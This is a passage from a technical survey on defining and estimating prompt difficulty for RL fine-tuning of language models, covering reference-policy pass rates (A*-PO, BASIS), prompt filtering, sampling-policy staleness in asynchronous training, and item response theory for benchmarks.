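With a finite sample, $\hat V^*$ is too low on average. The logarithm is concave, so overestimating the quantity inside it raises $\hat V^*$ by less than underestimating that quantity by the same amount lowers $\hat V^*$. With eight responses to the example prompt, the estimates average 0.29 instead of 0.39, partly because a sample with no correct response gives an estimate of zero. Brantley and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as $N$ grows, provided the reference success rate is not too close to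 zero.

This bias does limited harm when the current policy has just written the response, because $\hat V^*$ then acts only as a baseline. An error in it adds noise to the gradient, but the average gradient still points in the direction that improves the penalised objective. The noise still matters, since on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, a 3-billion-parameter model's training reward rose as $N$ increased, though its test accuracy levelled off at about $N = 8$.

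### Results, and a gap between theory and practice

Brantley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 7,500 MATH problems. The table gives the results for the largest model, which scored 62.8% on MATH500 before training. REBEL, another regression method, trains on pairs of responses. The hours for A\*-PO include the first stage.

| Method | Training time (hours) | Peak GPU memory | MATH500 accuracy | KL from reference |
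|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.5 | 93% | 74.4% | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 78% | 73.2% | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 99% | 74.6% | 0.124 |
| A\*-PO | 11.0 | 77% | 76.2% | 0.078 |

A\*-PO clearly saves time, but it may not improve accuracy. On 500 problems, a difference of two or three points could be due to chance, and at the two smaller sizes A\*-PO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other. In a separate test with responses of up to 16,384 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 21.6% on four competition benchmarks with A\*-PO, 21.0% with GRPO and 21.5% with PPO. A\*-PO took 49 hours, and the other two took about 90.

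GRPO also used only two responses per prompt in the MATH runs, while eight or 16 are common elsewhere. A pair has one correct and one incorrect response at most half the time, so this was a weak version of GRPO, although a larger group would have made it even slower. The paper's headline memory saving of over 30% comes from the comparison with REBEL. On MATH, its method and GRPO use nearly the same amount of memory.

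The experiments also depart from the theory by using $\beta = 0.5$ to compute $\hat V^*$ but $\beta = 0.001$ in the loss. For a reference success rate of 0.1, the stored value is about 0.25, while the optimal value for the objective in the loss is 0.998. With 0.998 as the baseline, a correct response would have an advantage of almost zero from the first step.

Brantley and colleagues tested several values of $\beta$ in the first stage. When $\beta$ is infinite, $\hat V^*$ equals the reference pass rate. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\hat V^*$ approaches 1 for any prompt with at least one correct response in the sample. Lowering $\beta$ from infinity towards 1/8 improved training reward and test accuracy, and the researchers suggest that lowering it further makes the estimate too optimistic. The most useful baseline was therefore above the reference pass rate but well below the true optimum.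 The current policy's pass rate is in the same range for much of training, which may be why these values worked.

The theoretical argument weakens further when a run has no penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, omits the penalty as "common practice" and finds that training remains stable. Without a penalty, the optimal value is 1 for every prompt the reference policy can solve at all, so the theory no longer gives a reason to measure how often that policy solves each one.

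### Predicting the current policy from reference pass rates

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, also measure the reference policy before training, but they use the results to estimate the current policy's success rate. For each prompt they store the pass rate $\hat p$ over 32 or 64 reference responses, and from it they compute

$$\hat V_\beta(x) = \frac{\hat p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-\hat p+\hat p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

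This is the optimal policy's success rate. The symbol $V^*$ stands for different quantities in the two papers, so its value for the example prompt at $\beta = 0.3$ is 0.76 in *BASIS* and 0.39 in A\*-PO.

The BASIS runs have no penalty, so $\beta$ is just an adjustable parameter. At each step, the method sets it to the value that best fits the latest rewards. A very large $\beta$ gives the reference pass rates, which are right for the first step. Lowering $\beta$ multiplies every prompt's predicted odds of success by the same factor. In runs on Qwen3-4B, $\beta$ settled at around 0.4 by step 80. At that value, a reference pass rate of 0.1 becomes a predicted success rate of 0.58.

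BASIS then corrects the prediction using the rest of the batch. The current policy writes one response to each prompt, and the baseline for prompt $i$ is

$$b_i = \hat V_i \cdot \frac{\sum_{j\neq i} r_j/(1-\hat V_j)}{\sum_{j\neq i} \hat V_j/(1-\hat V_j)},$$

where $r_j$ is the reward on prompt $j$. The fraction compares the rewards on the other prompts with the predicted ones. If they come out 10% higher than predicted, the baseline for prompt $i$ rises by 10% too. The sums leave out the prompt's own reward, so that its baseline does not depend on the response it is judging. (The choice of $\beta$ does use that reward, and Gong and colleagues suggest fitting $\beta$ on the previous batch to avoid this.)

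The estimates were tested on a partly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose success rates were measured with 256 responses per prompt. BASIS had a mean squared error 69% lower than that of REINFORCE++, which uses the batch's average reward as the baseline for every prompt. Its error was also lower than that of a GRPO group of eight, even though BASIS drew only one new response per prompt. The error more than doubles when the cache has eight responses per prompt instead of 64, so much of the accuracy comes from the stored responses.

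In training, BASIS roughly matched methods that use eight responses per prompt. Qwen3-4B averaged 47.3% on seven mathematics benchmarks after 150 steps with BASIS, compared with 47.1% after 300 steps of ordinary GRPO. Replacing groups of eight responses with BASIS lowered the average by 0.9 points in one variant of GRPO and 2.1 points in another. In the second variant, REINFORCE++ also beat BASIS by 1.4 points, though REINFORCE++ trained for twice as many steps.

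The BASIS run took 8.3 hours and the GRPO run 15.5, but this difference overstates the time saved. Both methods generate 512 responses per step, and BASIS takes 16.6 hours when it also runs for 300 steps. The saving therefore comes from stopping early, and is real only if GRPO needs all 300 steps. The reported hours also exclude the reference measurement, which generates 64 responses to each of 17,398 prompts. That is about 1.1 million responses, over seven times as many as the whole GRPO run generates. Gong and colleagues report that this took a few hours on the same four-GPU machine. A developer who trains once would lose much of the time saved, while one who runs many experiments from the same checkpoint could reuse the measurement.

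BASIS combines the two views of difficulty. It estimates the current policy's success rate using information from the frozen model, which takes little compute to obtain.

### Filtering prompts before training

The most common use of a frozen model is to filter prompts once before training, removing those that are too easy or too hard for the starting checkpoint.

Many recipes draw eight responses per prompt, but their thresholds differ. *VeriGraph* (2026), on data-analysis agents, keeps prompts with pass rates between 0.1 and 0.8, or one to six correct out of eight. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) uses the same range for one of its models and notes that sampling can stop as soon as the result is certain. For example, one success shows that a pass rate is above zero. *Sage-Med* (2026), on medical models, prioritizes prompts with two to six correct.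 *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) draws only five responses, and for instruction-following tasks it keeps prompts with pass rates above zero and up to 0.4.

Some recipes remove only the easy prompts. *Olmo 3* discards prompts for which more than 62.5% of sampled answers are correct, and it samples at the training temperature so that the filter measures the policy that training will start from. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) discards only prompts that the checkpoint always solves. None of these reports explains why its threshold is better than nearby values, and the variety of thresholds suggests that the exact cut-offs are largely convention.

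The evidence that filtering helps at all is stronger. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's reward barely rose when it was trained on an unfiltered mathematics dataset, but rose clearly when the dataset included only problems that the model solved in one to four of eight attempts. Part of this difference would appear even if the model learned the same amount, because removing the problems that it always or never solves makes the average reward easier to raise.

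Since the pass rates are fixed, developers can also reuse them for other models, though they sometimes do so more than the theory justifies. *INTELLECT-2* used a 7-billion-parameter model's pass rates to filter data for its 32-billion-parameter model. *Olmo 3* began its 32-billion-parameter run with data filtered for its 7-billion-parameter model, citing limited time and computation. In both cases, the pass rates came from a model other than the larger run's starting checkpoint. Both projects also dropped unanimous groups during training, which would remove many of the prompts for which the smaller model's pass rates were misleading.

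### The number ages

Under the *Sage-Med* rule, the example prompt has a 19% chance of falling in the priority range when the model's success rate on it is 0.1. The chance rises to 89% when the success rate reaches 0.6, but a filter that ran only once would probably have set the prompt aside already.

Several recipes therefore repeat the measurement. *Nemotron 3 Nano* measures all tasks again with the best checkpoint so far when progress stalls, and *Efficient Agentic Reasoning* filters the remaining data with intermediate checkpoints. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) updates its filter after every epoch, using results from the training run. It removes problems with 0% or 100% accuracy, but returns some of them later. Unsolved problems return with 10% probability in case the model has learned to solve them, and solved ones with 1% probability in case it has forgotten how.

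Even fairly recent records of prompt difficulty can mislead, and measurements from before training would be older still. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) selects prompts by their past results and then checks them against the current model. In a case study on MATH, most of the prompts that often passed the first stage but failed the second were relatively easy.

A correction like the one in BASIS solves only part of this problem. It assumes that training multiplies every prompt's odds of success by the same factor, so two prompts that both started with a success rate of 0.1 always get nearly the same baseline. If one has reached 0.6 and the other is still at 0.1, a shared baseline of 0.58 is close for the first and far too high for the second.

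### Prompts the reference never solves

A prompt with a pass rate of zero may be impossible or just hard. If eight responses are sampled, all eight will be wrong 66% of the time when the true success rate is 0.05, and 92% of the time when it is 0.01. *P1-VL* (2026), which covers models for physics olympiad problems with images, adds that the question itself may be malformed. Its developers send such prompts through a repair process that uses another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, instead of deleting them outright.

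The formula for $V^*$ is most sensitive to the reference success rate near zero, where the sample is least informative. At $\beta = 0.001$, the optimal value is 0.995 for a prompt with a reference success rate of 0.01 and 0 for an impossible one. If all eight sampled responses are wrong, $\hat V^*$ is 0 for both prompts. BASIS has the same problem despite its larger cache, because a prompt with a success rate of 0.01 goes unsolved in 64 attempts about 53% of the time, and BASIS then uses a baseline of zero.

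Brantley and colleagues accept this limitation because they consider reinforcement learning unlikely to teach a model to solve problems it essentially never solves at the start. Dropping every prompt with eight wrong responses cut the training time of A\*-PO by 28% and slightly raised its MATH500 score. This result supports using the filter for problems like those in MATH500, but the filter is riskier for a developer who wants the model to solve harder problems.

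Many prompts that look impossible are solvable. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib et al., 2026) re-examines a rule that excludes hard prompts if they earned no reward during training. In a test with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 1,023 MATH problems, the rule excluded 218 prompts, but the model solved 116 of them at least once when given 128 attempts. The paper also compares two filters that removed 5.0% and 27.6% of the usable training signal. The resulting models differed by less than one point in accuracy, though the experiment was too small to measure a difference of that size reliably.

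## The case for the policy that produced the responses

The sampling policy generated the responses in a training batch, and it may differ from both the current policy and the reference policy. One argument for using its success rate to define prompt difficulty is that an advantage measures how much better a response was than expected, and a natural baseline is how well the policy that generated the response usually does on that prompt.

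The example prompt has a success rate of 0.4 under the sampling policy and 0.6 under the current one. If the baseline is 0.4, correct responses get an advantage of 0.6 and wrong ones get −0.4, which averages to zero over the sampling policy's responses. If the baseline is 0.6, the advantages are 0.4 and −0.6. They average −0.2, so the batch looks bad even though the sampling policy did as well as it usually does.

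Group methods such as GRPO measure difficulty under the policy that produced the responses by default, because a group's pass rate estimates that policy's success rate. When a network predicts success instead, designers have to choose the policy explicitly. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a robot-control model that folds clothes and predicts its own chance of success. The system records these predictions during each episode and never recomputes them, because "P(success) is policy-dependent" and because the model's predictions become extreme on episodes it has already trained on. As an episode ages, the system relies less on the recorded prediction and more on how often the robot succeeds with that garment. The entry beat 61 other teams in the online round of a folding competition, but Larchenko ran few ablations, so nobody knows how much this rule contributed.

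### Why the sampling policy differs from the current one

Making several updates per batch, as in the *HTPO* runs, already leaves the sampling policy a few steps behind the policy being trained, and asynchronous generation widens the gap. Response lengths vary so much that waiting for the slowest response leaves most of the hardware idle. *ARC* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a production run in which, at one step, the median response had about 13,400 tokens and the longest hit the limit of 100,000. Asynchronous systems therefore keep generating while the model trains, and most of them limit the resulting staleness. *T1* (2026), a paper on agents that work in a computer terminal, fixes it at exactly one update. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, allows up to five and drops any response that contains an older token. *RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025)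 describes Apple's training system, which usually loads new weights into the sampler every 16 updates and accepts responses up to 32 updates old.

The two policies can differ even when their weights are identical. Developers usually generate responses with one program and train with another, and the programs add up the same numbers in different orders. In bfloat16, a low-precision number format, the order changes how the sums round, so the programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Zhou and colleagues found that the ratio between the two probabilities was not exactly 1 even when training used only fresh responses. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this numerical mismatch from cases where the computation itself differs, such as when the program generating responses uses a compressed version of the context.

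Researchers disagree about how to find the sampling policy's probabilities. Zhou and colleagues recompute them with a copy of the old weights, in a trainer modified to imitate the sampler's arithmetic. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead stores the probabilities from generation, because a recomputed value may not match the one that produced the token. A pass rate avoids this problem because it counts correct responses that the sampler generated, so it already includes the effects of rounding.

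### The old policy's success rate inside GRPO

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out where GRPO leads if each round of training starts from the previous round's policy. In round $n$, the old policy $\pi_{n-1}$ writes the responses, and its success rate $p_{n-1}$ determines the advantages. Leaving out GRPO's clipping and assuming large groups, the new policy maximises

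$$\omega^+ p_\pi - \omega^-(1-p_\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\omega^+$ and $\omega^-$ are the sizes of GRPO's advantages for a correct and a wrong response at a pass rate of $p_{n-1}$, with a small constant $\varepsilon$ added to the variance to prevent division by zero. Mroueh calls this a contrastive loss, since it raises the probability of correct responses and lowers that of wrong ones. The old policy's success rate sets the two weights.

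The new policy's success rate $p_\pi$ appears in both terms, with a total coefficient of $\omega^+ + \omega^- = 1/\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}$. The problem is therefore the ordinary penalised objective with the reward multiplied by that number. Its solution multiplies the reference policy's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$ when the reward is 0 or 1, so here

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right).$$

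This formula contains the success rates of two policies. The reference policy's rate sets the starting odds for every round, because the penalty always pulls towards the reference. The old policy's rate determines how far the round moves from those odds. Both policies therefore define difficulty in GRPO with a penalty, but in different roles.

For the example prompt, $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$. With $\beta = 1$, the success rate rises from there to 0.76 in the first round, then falls to 0.53 and 0.45, where it stays. It overshoots because the first round divides by a small standard deviation (0.3), which makes the reward large compared with the penalty. By the second round the standard deviation has grown, and the penalty pulls the policy part of the way back.

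Mroueh proves that any fixed point of this recursion is above the reference success rate if that rate is strictly between 0 and 1. The exponential is greater than 1 whatever the old policy's success rate is, so every round ends with better odds than the reference policy's. The success rate can still fall from one round to the next, as it does in the example. The recursion can also have more than one fixed point. In the example, a policy that reached 0.98 would continue towards 1 instead of settling at 0.45, so the old policy can affect where training ends as well as how it gets there. Mroueh guarantees convergence only if training starts close enough to a fixed point and $\beta$ is large enough.

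Mroueh tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for one epoch on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with $\beta = 0.1$. The average success rate on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Some questions quickly reached a success rate of 1, others oscillated, and those that the reference policy never solved barely improved.

These results are in the direction the theory predicts, but smaller. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies the odds of success by at least $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, so almost any question that the reference policy sometimes solves should reach a success rate of about 1. Questions that the reference policy never solves may explain part of the shortfall. The theory also assumes that each round finds the exact optimum and that the model can adjust its responses to each prompt independently, but the run made ten updates per batch and tested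 the model on questions outside the training set.

### Making the sampling policy the reference

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* gives both roles to the sampling policy. Its method, OAPL, adapts A\*-PO by penalising divergence from the policy that generated the responses instead of from the starting checkpoint. The formula for $V^*$ stays the same, but the expectation is now over the sampling policy's responses, so the group's pass rate gives the estimate $\hat V^*$. As the coefficient $\beta$ falls, this estimate moves from the group's mean reward towards its maximum. If three of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.375 and the maximum is 1. The estimate is 0.39 at $\beta = 10$, 0.50 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.90 at $\beta = 0.1$. Lowering $\beta$ therefore changes what each response is compared with, from the sampling policy's usual result to its best result in the group.

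After $L$ updates, OAPL copies the current weights to the sampler, which becomes the new reference, and deletes all stored responses. Deleting them ensures that each $\hat V^*$ comes from a single policy.

Moving the reference changes where training ends. If each round of OAPL found the exact optimum, it would multiply the previous round's final odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. The table compares this with Mroueh's recursion for the example prompt at $\beta = 1$.

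| Round | GRPO, penalty towards a fixed reference | OAPL, penalty towards the latest sampling policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.86 |

GRPO moves faster at first because it also divides by the standard deviation. But its fixed reference keeps pulling the policy back, while OAPL's penalty only limits how far the policy moves in one round.

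Like the A\*-PO experiments, the OAPL experiments depart from this theory by using $\beta = 1$ to compute $\hat V^*$ and $\beta = 0.001$ in the loss. At $\beta = 1$, the estimate is never more than about 0.12 above the group's pass rate, so OAPL's baseline is close to GRPO's. With old responses, a mismatch between the two coefficients can change what the model learns as well as add noise, so the argument for these settings is empirical.

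The mathematics experiments used Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 to compare OAPL, at $L = 50$, with a version of GRPO that corrects for the gap between sampler and trainer and uses responses at most one iteration old. OAPL scored higher on three competition benchmarks, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts. Its responses also stayed more varied, and training remained stable at $L = 100$. Each score is the average of the best results from three runs. The researchers chose OAPL's two coefficients from four combinations and describe no similar search for GRPO, which may have given OAPL a small advantage.

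A programming experiment used much older responses. Starting from a 14-billion-parameter model, the researchers generated eight responses per prompt, trained for about 400 updates without refreshing them, and then repeated the process on a smaller set of prompts. On 279 LiveCodeBench problems, the resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same checkpoint with a form of GRPO. Training with OAPL used about 200,000 responses, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder.

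These results show that a method can learn from very old responses if it uses the policy that generated them as its reference. They don't show that the sampling policy's success rate is a better baseline than the current policy's, because the GRPO runs also took their baseline from the sampling policy.

### Measuring staleness

When a response takes long enough to write, the sampler may receive new weights halfway through, so different tokens come from different versions of the model. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, therefore measure staleness token by token. If version $v_t$ wrote token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens, the trainer was at version $c$ when the response was finished, and the trainer uses it at version $j$, the average staleness is

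$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(j-v_t) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c-v_t)}_{\text{generation}} + \underbrace{(j-c)}_{\text{waiting}}.$$

Suppose version 10 writes the first 60% of a response and version 12 writes the rest. The response then waits in a queue until version 15. Its staleness is 4.2 updates, of which 1.2 come from generation and 3 from waiting.

Li and colleagues found that accepting staler responses slowed early training of Qwen3-8B, most clearly with a limit of eight updates. Their method, PACE, discards responses when the queue grows longer than the trainer needs. It counts waiting time in full but discounts generation staleness if the newer model assigns similar probabilities to the part already written. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks at each method's best evaluation in the first 300 steps.

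| Method | Qwen3-8B, no tools | Qwen3-4B, with a code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Filter by version age alone | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

PACE keeps most of the speed of asynchronous training. In a timing test on six GPUs, an update took 28 seconds with PACE, 26 without a filter and 97 with synchronous training. The large gain over unfiltered training in the last column is less reliable because the PACE run used four GPUs for generation and the unfiltered run used two.

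When Li and colleagues generated responses with a fixed policy, groups with lower pass rates tended to be staler, probably because hard problems take longer to answer. The simpler filter, which uses only version numbers, can therefore remove hard prompts without measuring difficulty. Consistent with this, the model trained with that filter earned higher rewards late in training than the synchronously trained model but scored lower on the benchmarks without tools.

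A version count is also a poor guide to how much the policy has changed. Zhou and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model learned about as much per update with a staleness limit of 32 as with 16, while the average update took 45 seconds instead of 75. But high staleness slowed learning in a 3-billion-parameter model with only ten training samples. Hu and colleagues distinguish policy lag, the age of the sampling policy in updates, from policy drift, how far the token probabilities have moved. Their method discards a response if its average drift is too large. Accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates without this check but continued to improve with it.

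### Groups written by several versions

GRPO's baseline is easy to interpret when one policy generates the whole group. In asynchronous systems, a group often contains responses from more than one version of the policy. ARC, for example, can pause a group whose responses seem likely to all receive the same reward and finish it in a later step, after the model has changed.

Suppose one version of the model, with a success rate of 0.4, generates half of a group's responses, and a later version, with a success rate of 0.6, generates the other half. The group's pass rate will be about 0.5, which is neither version's success rate. Relative to that pass rate, the older responses have an average advantage of −0.1 and the newer ones +0.1, so a response gets credit just for coming from a better model. Weighting each response by its exact probability ratio would remove this effect on average, but practical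 methods clip or simplify the ratios.

A response that spans two versions is even harder to interpret. Its success rate is well defined as the chance of a correct answer when one version starts and another takes over at a given token, but no saved model has that rate. *K2-Horizon* corrects each token's probability ratio using the version that generated it. This accounts for the token's probability, but the group average still mixes versions.

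Theory is of little help here. In *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, He, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove that a form of GRPO converges with stale responses, but they assume that each group comes from a single version, even if a batch contains several. Zhang and colleagues limit how many times ARC can resume a group, but did not directly measure whether an update in the middle of a group distorts its advantages. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), on models for software agents, describes a training system that can discard a whole group if one response is too old, which keeps groups complete but not necessarily on one version. If one version has to finish the group, the faster responses grow stale while the slowest one finishes, as *Li²SAO* (2026) points out.

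For short lags, the distortion is probably small. If training raises a prompt's success rate steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 over 300 updates, the rate changes by about 0.01 during a lag of eight updates. That is much smaller than the sampling error in the mathematics runs with PACE, which used groups of twelve responses. At a success rate of 0.5, the pass rate of such a group has a standard error of about 0.14. Those runs also let responses continue across weight updates, and PACE still matched synchronous training. But at OAPL's lag of 400 updates, the success rates of the current policy and the one that produced the responses could differ by the full 0.4, which is a good reason for OAPL's rule of never mixing versions.

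Hu and colleagues draw a single response, rather than a group, for each of 128 prompts and use the batch's average reward as the baseline for every prompt. The responses may come from several versions of the model. In a controlled comparison at a lag of about four updates, this method came within 0.5 points of one that drew four responses to each of 32 prompts and used each prompt's own pass rate. The batch average is not any policy's success rate on a particular prompt, so an accurate baseline seems to have mattered little in this run. Covering four times as many prompts per update may also have compensated for the cruder baseline.

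## The case for a population of models: item response theory

The reference, sampling and current policies each have their own success rate on a prompt. Item response theory (IRT) explains such differences by the difficulty of the question and the ability of the model answering it. On this view, difficulty should be estimated from many models' answers rather than defined by a single policy. Researchers estimate one difficulty for each question and one ability for each model, then use the two to calculate any model's success rate on a question.

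Educational testers developed item response theory because a pass rate depends on both the question's difficulty and the students' ability. If 80% of a class answers a question correctly, the question may be easy or the class may be strong. The same students' answers to other questions help to tell these explanations apart. The theory's main advantage, according to *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025), is that a question's estimated characteristics do not depend on which people answered it. Testers can therefore compare two questions that different people answered, but they need a larger sample of test takers.

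### The Rasch model

The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each question a difficulty $b$ and each model an ability $\theta$. The success rate is

$$p = \sigma(\theta - b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

Ability and difficulty lie on the same scale, and a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty solves it half the time. On a question with difficulty $b = 1$, models with abilities of −1, 0 and 2 have success rates of about 0.12, 0.27 and 0.73.

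Rearranging the formula gives $\ln(p/(1-p)) = \theta - b$, so the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. Suppose one question is 2 units harder than another. A strong model might solve the harder question 88% of the time and the easier one 98%, while a weak model might solve them 12% and 50% of the time. The success rates differ by 10 points for the strong model and 38 for the weak one, but the log-odds differ by 2 for both. In IRT, difficulty belongs to the question alone in the sense that this difference in log-odds is the same for every model.

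The Rasch model also matches the theory of penalised training. Reaching the optimal policy multiplies the odds of success on every prompt by $e^{1/\beta}$. In the Rasch model, this adds $1/\beta$ to the trained model's ability and leaves every prompt's difficulty unchanged.

Several recent projects fit this model with language models as the test takers. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) uses the resulting difficulties to study how well training on easy examples carries over to hard ones, and vice versa. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) starts from Rasch difficulties, has language models propose explanations for why some questions are harder than others, and keeps those that work best on new questions.

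### Discrimination and guessing

The Rasch model assumes that every question separates weak models from strong ones equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each question a discrimination $a$:

$$p = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big).$$

With a high $a$, the success rate jumps from near 0 to near 1 as ability passes $b$. With a low $a$, it rises slowly. The three-parameter model adds a guessing rate $c$:

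$$p = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big).$$

Here $c$ is the success rate of a model far too weak to solve the question. It is about 0.25 for blind guesses among four options and close to zero for a free-form numerical answer. The table shows how these parameters change the success rates on a question with $b = 1$.

| Model of the question | $\theta = -1$ | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
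| Rasch | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| High discrimination, $a = 2$ | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Low discrimination, $a = 0.5$ | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Guessing, $a = 1$ and $c = 0.25$ | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

When questions differ in discrimination, which one is harder can depend on the model's ability. If question A has $b = 1$ and $a = 2$, and question B has $b = 1.2$ and $a = 0.5$, a model with ability 0 solves A 12% of the time and B 35% of the time. A model with ability 2 solves A 88% of the time and B only 60%. B has the higher $b$, but it is easier than A for the weaker model.

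Discrimination also changes how models are scored. Under the Rasch model, two models that answer the same questions and get the same number right receive the same ability estimate. Under the two-parameter model, a correct answer counts in proportion to the question's discrimination. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluators should state what they mean by capability, points out that two models with equal accuracy can therefore receive different ability estimates.

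Very low discrimination often means that a question is faulty, though it can have other causes. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that many questions with very low discrimination had the wrong answer marked as correct. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted the two-parameter model to MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In high school mathematics, 121 of 270 questions had a discrimination of zero, compared with 5 of 193 in high school government and politics. The models had to pick an option without writing out any working, which may be why success on the mathematics questions had so little to do with ability.

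### Why the scale needs an anchor

Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the success rates, because the formula depends only on $\theta - b$. If the question above had $b = 6$ and the three models had abilities of 4, 5 and 7, their success rates would still be 0.12, 0.27 and 0.73. Researchers can't tell these versions apart with any amount of data, so they have to fix the zero by convention. In the two-parameter model they also have to fix the unit, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves the success rates unchanged.

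Papers set the scale for ability and difficulty in different ways. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, set the average ability in their population to zero. Takayama and Shimizu set the average to zero and the standard deviation to one in a reference group of models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, anchor their scale to the WinoGrande benchmark, giving it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

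If the average ability is set to zero, adding a model to the population shifts every difficulty. For example, if three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, adding a fourth with an ability of 4 raises the average to 1. Recentring then subtracts 1 from every ability and difficulty, so a question with $b = 1$ becomes one with $b = 0$, even though no success rate has changed. A difficulty of 1 therefore means little without a description of the population used to set the scale.

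The choice of population can also change which questions count as harder. In the example with questions A and B, a Rasch model fitted to models with abilities near 0 would rate A as harder, while one fitted to models with abilities near 2 would rate B as harder. The independence that Säuberli and colleagues describe holds only as far as the chosen formula fits the data.

Their own experiment shows that difficulties estimated from students are a poor substitute for ones estimated from models. They compared the probability that each of 18 language models gave to the correct option with the share of students who chose it. The highest correlations, on a set of reading questions for English learners, ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. On some fourth-grade history questions, several models were more confident about the questions that students found harder.

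Each member of the population is also a policy, with settings as well as weights. Krsteski and Meyer count each combination of a model and the software it acts through as one test taker, so their 216 models and 90 programs yield 497 distinct agents.

### Fitting the parameters

The data are a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. The entry $R_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ answered question $j$ correctly and 0 if it did not. Fitting means choosing the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most likely, by maximising

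$$\sum_{i,j}\big[R_{ij}\ln p_{ij} + (1-R_{ij})\ln(1-p_{ij})\big].$$

The sum includes only tested pairs, so the table can have gaps. In the Rasch model, the best-fitting difficulty for a question is the one at which the predicted number of correct answers equals the actual number, and the same holds for each model's ability. Takayama and Shimizu update the abilities while holding the difficulties fixed, then update the difficulties while holding the abilities fixed, reset the scale to its anchor, and repeat until the estimates converge.

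This procedure gives no finite difficulty for a question that no model has solved, because the predicted number of correct answers reaches zero only as $b$ goes to infinity. Krsteski and Meyer describe a related problem with sparse tables, where an error in the estimated ability of a model with few results pushes the difficulties of the questions it answered in the opposite direction. They therefore use a prior that favours moderate values and estimate a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single number.

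In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in a question's parameters fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, and the error in a model's ability fell in the same way with the number of questions. Even if all abilities were known exactly and every model had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, one answer from each of 100 models would leave a standard error of about 0.2 in the question's difficulty, $b$. One hundred answers from a single model would measure that model's log-odds on the question equally well. Using a population therefore doesn't reduce the number of new answers needed to measure difficulty, unless the answers have already been collected, as is often the case with public leaderboards.

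More informative answers also help. When a multiple-choice test provides the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, Takayama and Shimizu use that probability in place of the 0 or 1 in the formula above, a technique called fractional-response fitting. They can also combine these probabilities with right-or-wrong answers from other models, or directly use one model's pass rate over several attempts, such as three out of eight.

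In a simulation that started with 100 models with right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 models with probabilities reduced the error in the question parameters slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. But adding a few models with right-or-wrong answers to a sample of models with probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the method gives the noisier right-or-wrong answers the same weight as the probabilities.

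On real data, the response format affected the estimated abilities. Takayama and Shimizu combined probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, with right-or-wrong records from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project. Only 22 of the 6,544 model entries appeared in both, and for these the HELM records tended to give higher estimates. Much of the gap in average scores disappeared when the researchers scored only each model's most probable option.

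Temperature explains why this would happen. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 is right 60% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0, the setting used in the HELM runs. The two leaderboards in effect measured different policies with the same weights.

### Shorter and adaptive benchmarks

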